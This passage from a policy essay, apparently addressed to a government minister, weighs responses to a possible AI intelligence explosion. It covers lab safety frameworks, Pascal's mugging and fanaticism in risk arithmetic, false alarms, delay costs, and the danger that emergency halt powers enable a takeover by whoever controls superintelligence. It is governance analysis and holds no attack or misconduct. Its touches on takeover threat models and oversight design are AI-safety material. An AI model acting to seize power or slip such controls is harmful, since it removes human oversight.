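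OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is stricter as written. When a model reaches the High level for self-improvement, OpenAI must protect it with strong security controls. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI itself judges whether a model has reached either level. It may also lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, as long as it announces the change and stays more protective than the rival. Since OpenAI has said it is rewriting the framework, a minister should be wary of relying on the duty to halt.

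Google DeepMind's framework recommends a level of security for each of its research thresholds. In September 2025 the company extended its safety reviews, which had covered public launches, to large-scale internal use of models that reach those thresholds. This addresses the right danger, but Google decides whether a review shows an acceptable risk, and promising to review does not commit it to stopping.

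### Pascal's mugging

A well-known problem with expected-loss arithmetic is that large enough stakes can make up for any nonzero probability, however small. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an unarmed mugger who asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him with magic. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie but can't rule it out, so the mugger raises the offer. If Pascal gives him one chance in a quadrillion of keeping his word, the mugger can promise a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life. The expected gain is then a thousand days, which is worth far more than a wallet, so Pascal hands it over.

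Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if it would give up any modest, certain benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of a good enough outcome. The same applies to avoiding losses. The obvious objection is that such a rule lets whoever makes the most extravagant claims determine the decision. Some philosophers would therefore treat tiny probabilities as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set the threshold at one in 10,000, and Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), defends a much lower one.

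Any threshold below which risks are ignored gives answers that depend on how the risk is divided. A 10% chance over five years is about one in 17,000 per day, so an official who applied Buffon's rule of ignoring probabilities below one in 10,000 every morning would ignore the risk for the whole five years.

Hayden Wilkinson argues the other side in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). It seems reasonable to trade a certain benefit for a very slightly smaller chance of a vastly larger one, and then to keep making trades of the same kind. Enough of these trades lead to a minute chance of something enormous. Anyone who rejects that outcome must either say that at some step a minuscule drop in probability outweighs any improvement in the prize, however great, or accept circular preferences. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas reach much the same choice in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous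 Values*, and find that every option has consequences most people would find very hard to accept. The debate is still open, and a government seems unlikely to settle it.

The minister doesn't need it settled. At 10%, a 1-unit measure that cuts the probability by a tenth is worth taking if the loss exceeds 100 units. At one in a billion, the loss would have to exceed 10 billion units, so the decision would depend almost entirely on the size of the imagined disaster. Evidence can also move an estimate of several percent, as METR's report did, but it's hard to think of an observation from which anyone could tell whether one in a billion should be one in ten billion. Even the analyst's 2% for a catastrophe is 200 times Buffon's limit.

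The value of a measure also depends on how much it changes the probability. Suppose a new inspection office would lower the chance of a catastrophe by only one in a million. If the catastrophe would kill all 69 million people in the country, the office would prevent 69 deaths on average. A government that spends up to £2 million to prevent one expected death on the roads should be willing to spend £138 million on the office. (The effect and the price are illustrative.) This is ordinary public spending, even though such a small change in probability looks like Pascal's problem, and it doesn't count anyone who hasn't been born. The argument comes closer to fanaticism when the effect is far smaller and an advocate makes up for it with trillions of possible future people.

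### What overreaction would cost

The 1,000 units leave something out. An explosion that went well could bring medical cures and other benefits forward by years or decades, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose it would be worth 500 units in the 80% of cases without a catastrophe. The average loss is then

$$0.2\times 5{,}000-0.8\times 500=600$$

units, and the expensive measure pays only above 16.7%, which is outside the analyst's range. The cheap one now pays above 1.7% and survives. People who favour a slowdown often reply that a cure can wait while extinction is final. That is true of the cure but not of the patients who die waiting for it. The finality of extinction is also a reason to set the catastrophe's cost very high, and a minister who has already done so shouldn't count it again.

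False alarms are likely even with a good test. Suppose, again for illustration, that a developer has a 20% chance of tripling its pace within three years, and that evaluators would detect a real tripling 80% of the time and report one 10% of the time when none had happened. The probability of a real alarm is then 16% and of a false one 8%, so a third of all alarms are false. After one expensive false alarm, officials may ignore the next warning. The best protection is to start with a response that is easy to reverse, such as more evaluators or a short delay, and to reserve a long halt for when a second source confirms the first.

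Anthropic's six-week delay gives some idea of how far a short delay sets a company back. Amodei called the pauses in releasing models "costly". He thinks American companies usually lead Chinese ones by at most six to twelve months, and six weeks is between a tenth and a quarter of that lead. But WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's share price proves very little, but it weakens the claim that investors would never tolerate a delay.

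Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing AI development altogether, partly because an authoritarian state might then build advanced AI first. He has a commercial reason to say so, but the argument could be right anyway. It is strongest against a long halt by one country alone, and much weaker against security work, reporting requirements or a slowdown that rivals also accept.

The power to stop AI research is also dangerous. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except a favoured one, and MacAskill and Moorhouse count a takeover by the people who control superintelligence among the main dangers of an intelligence explosion. An emergency power could therefore cause one of the disasters it was meant to prevent. Parliament can reduce this danger by applying the same threshold to every developer, assigning the measurement to a body that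 can't order a halt, and making any order expire unless Parliament renews it. These limits would slow the response by days or weeks, which is a serious drawback when the whole event might take six months.

A joint slowdown with other countries would avoid some of these drawbacks, but each side would need a way to check that the others were complying. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare tools for verifying such agreements. Those tools also take time to develop, so a government that might want an agreement in 2028 has to start funding them before it knows whether it will want one.
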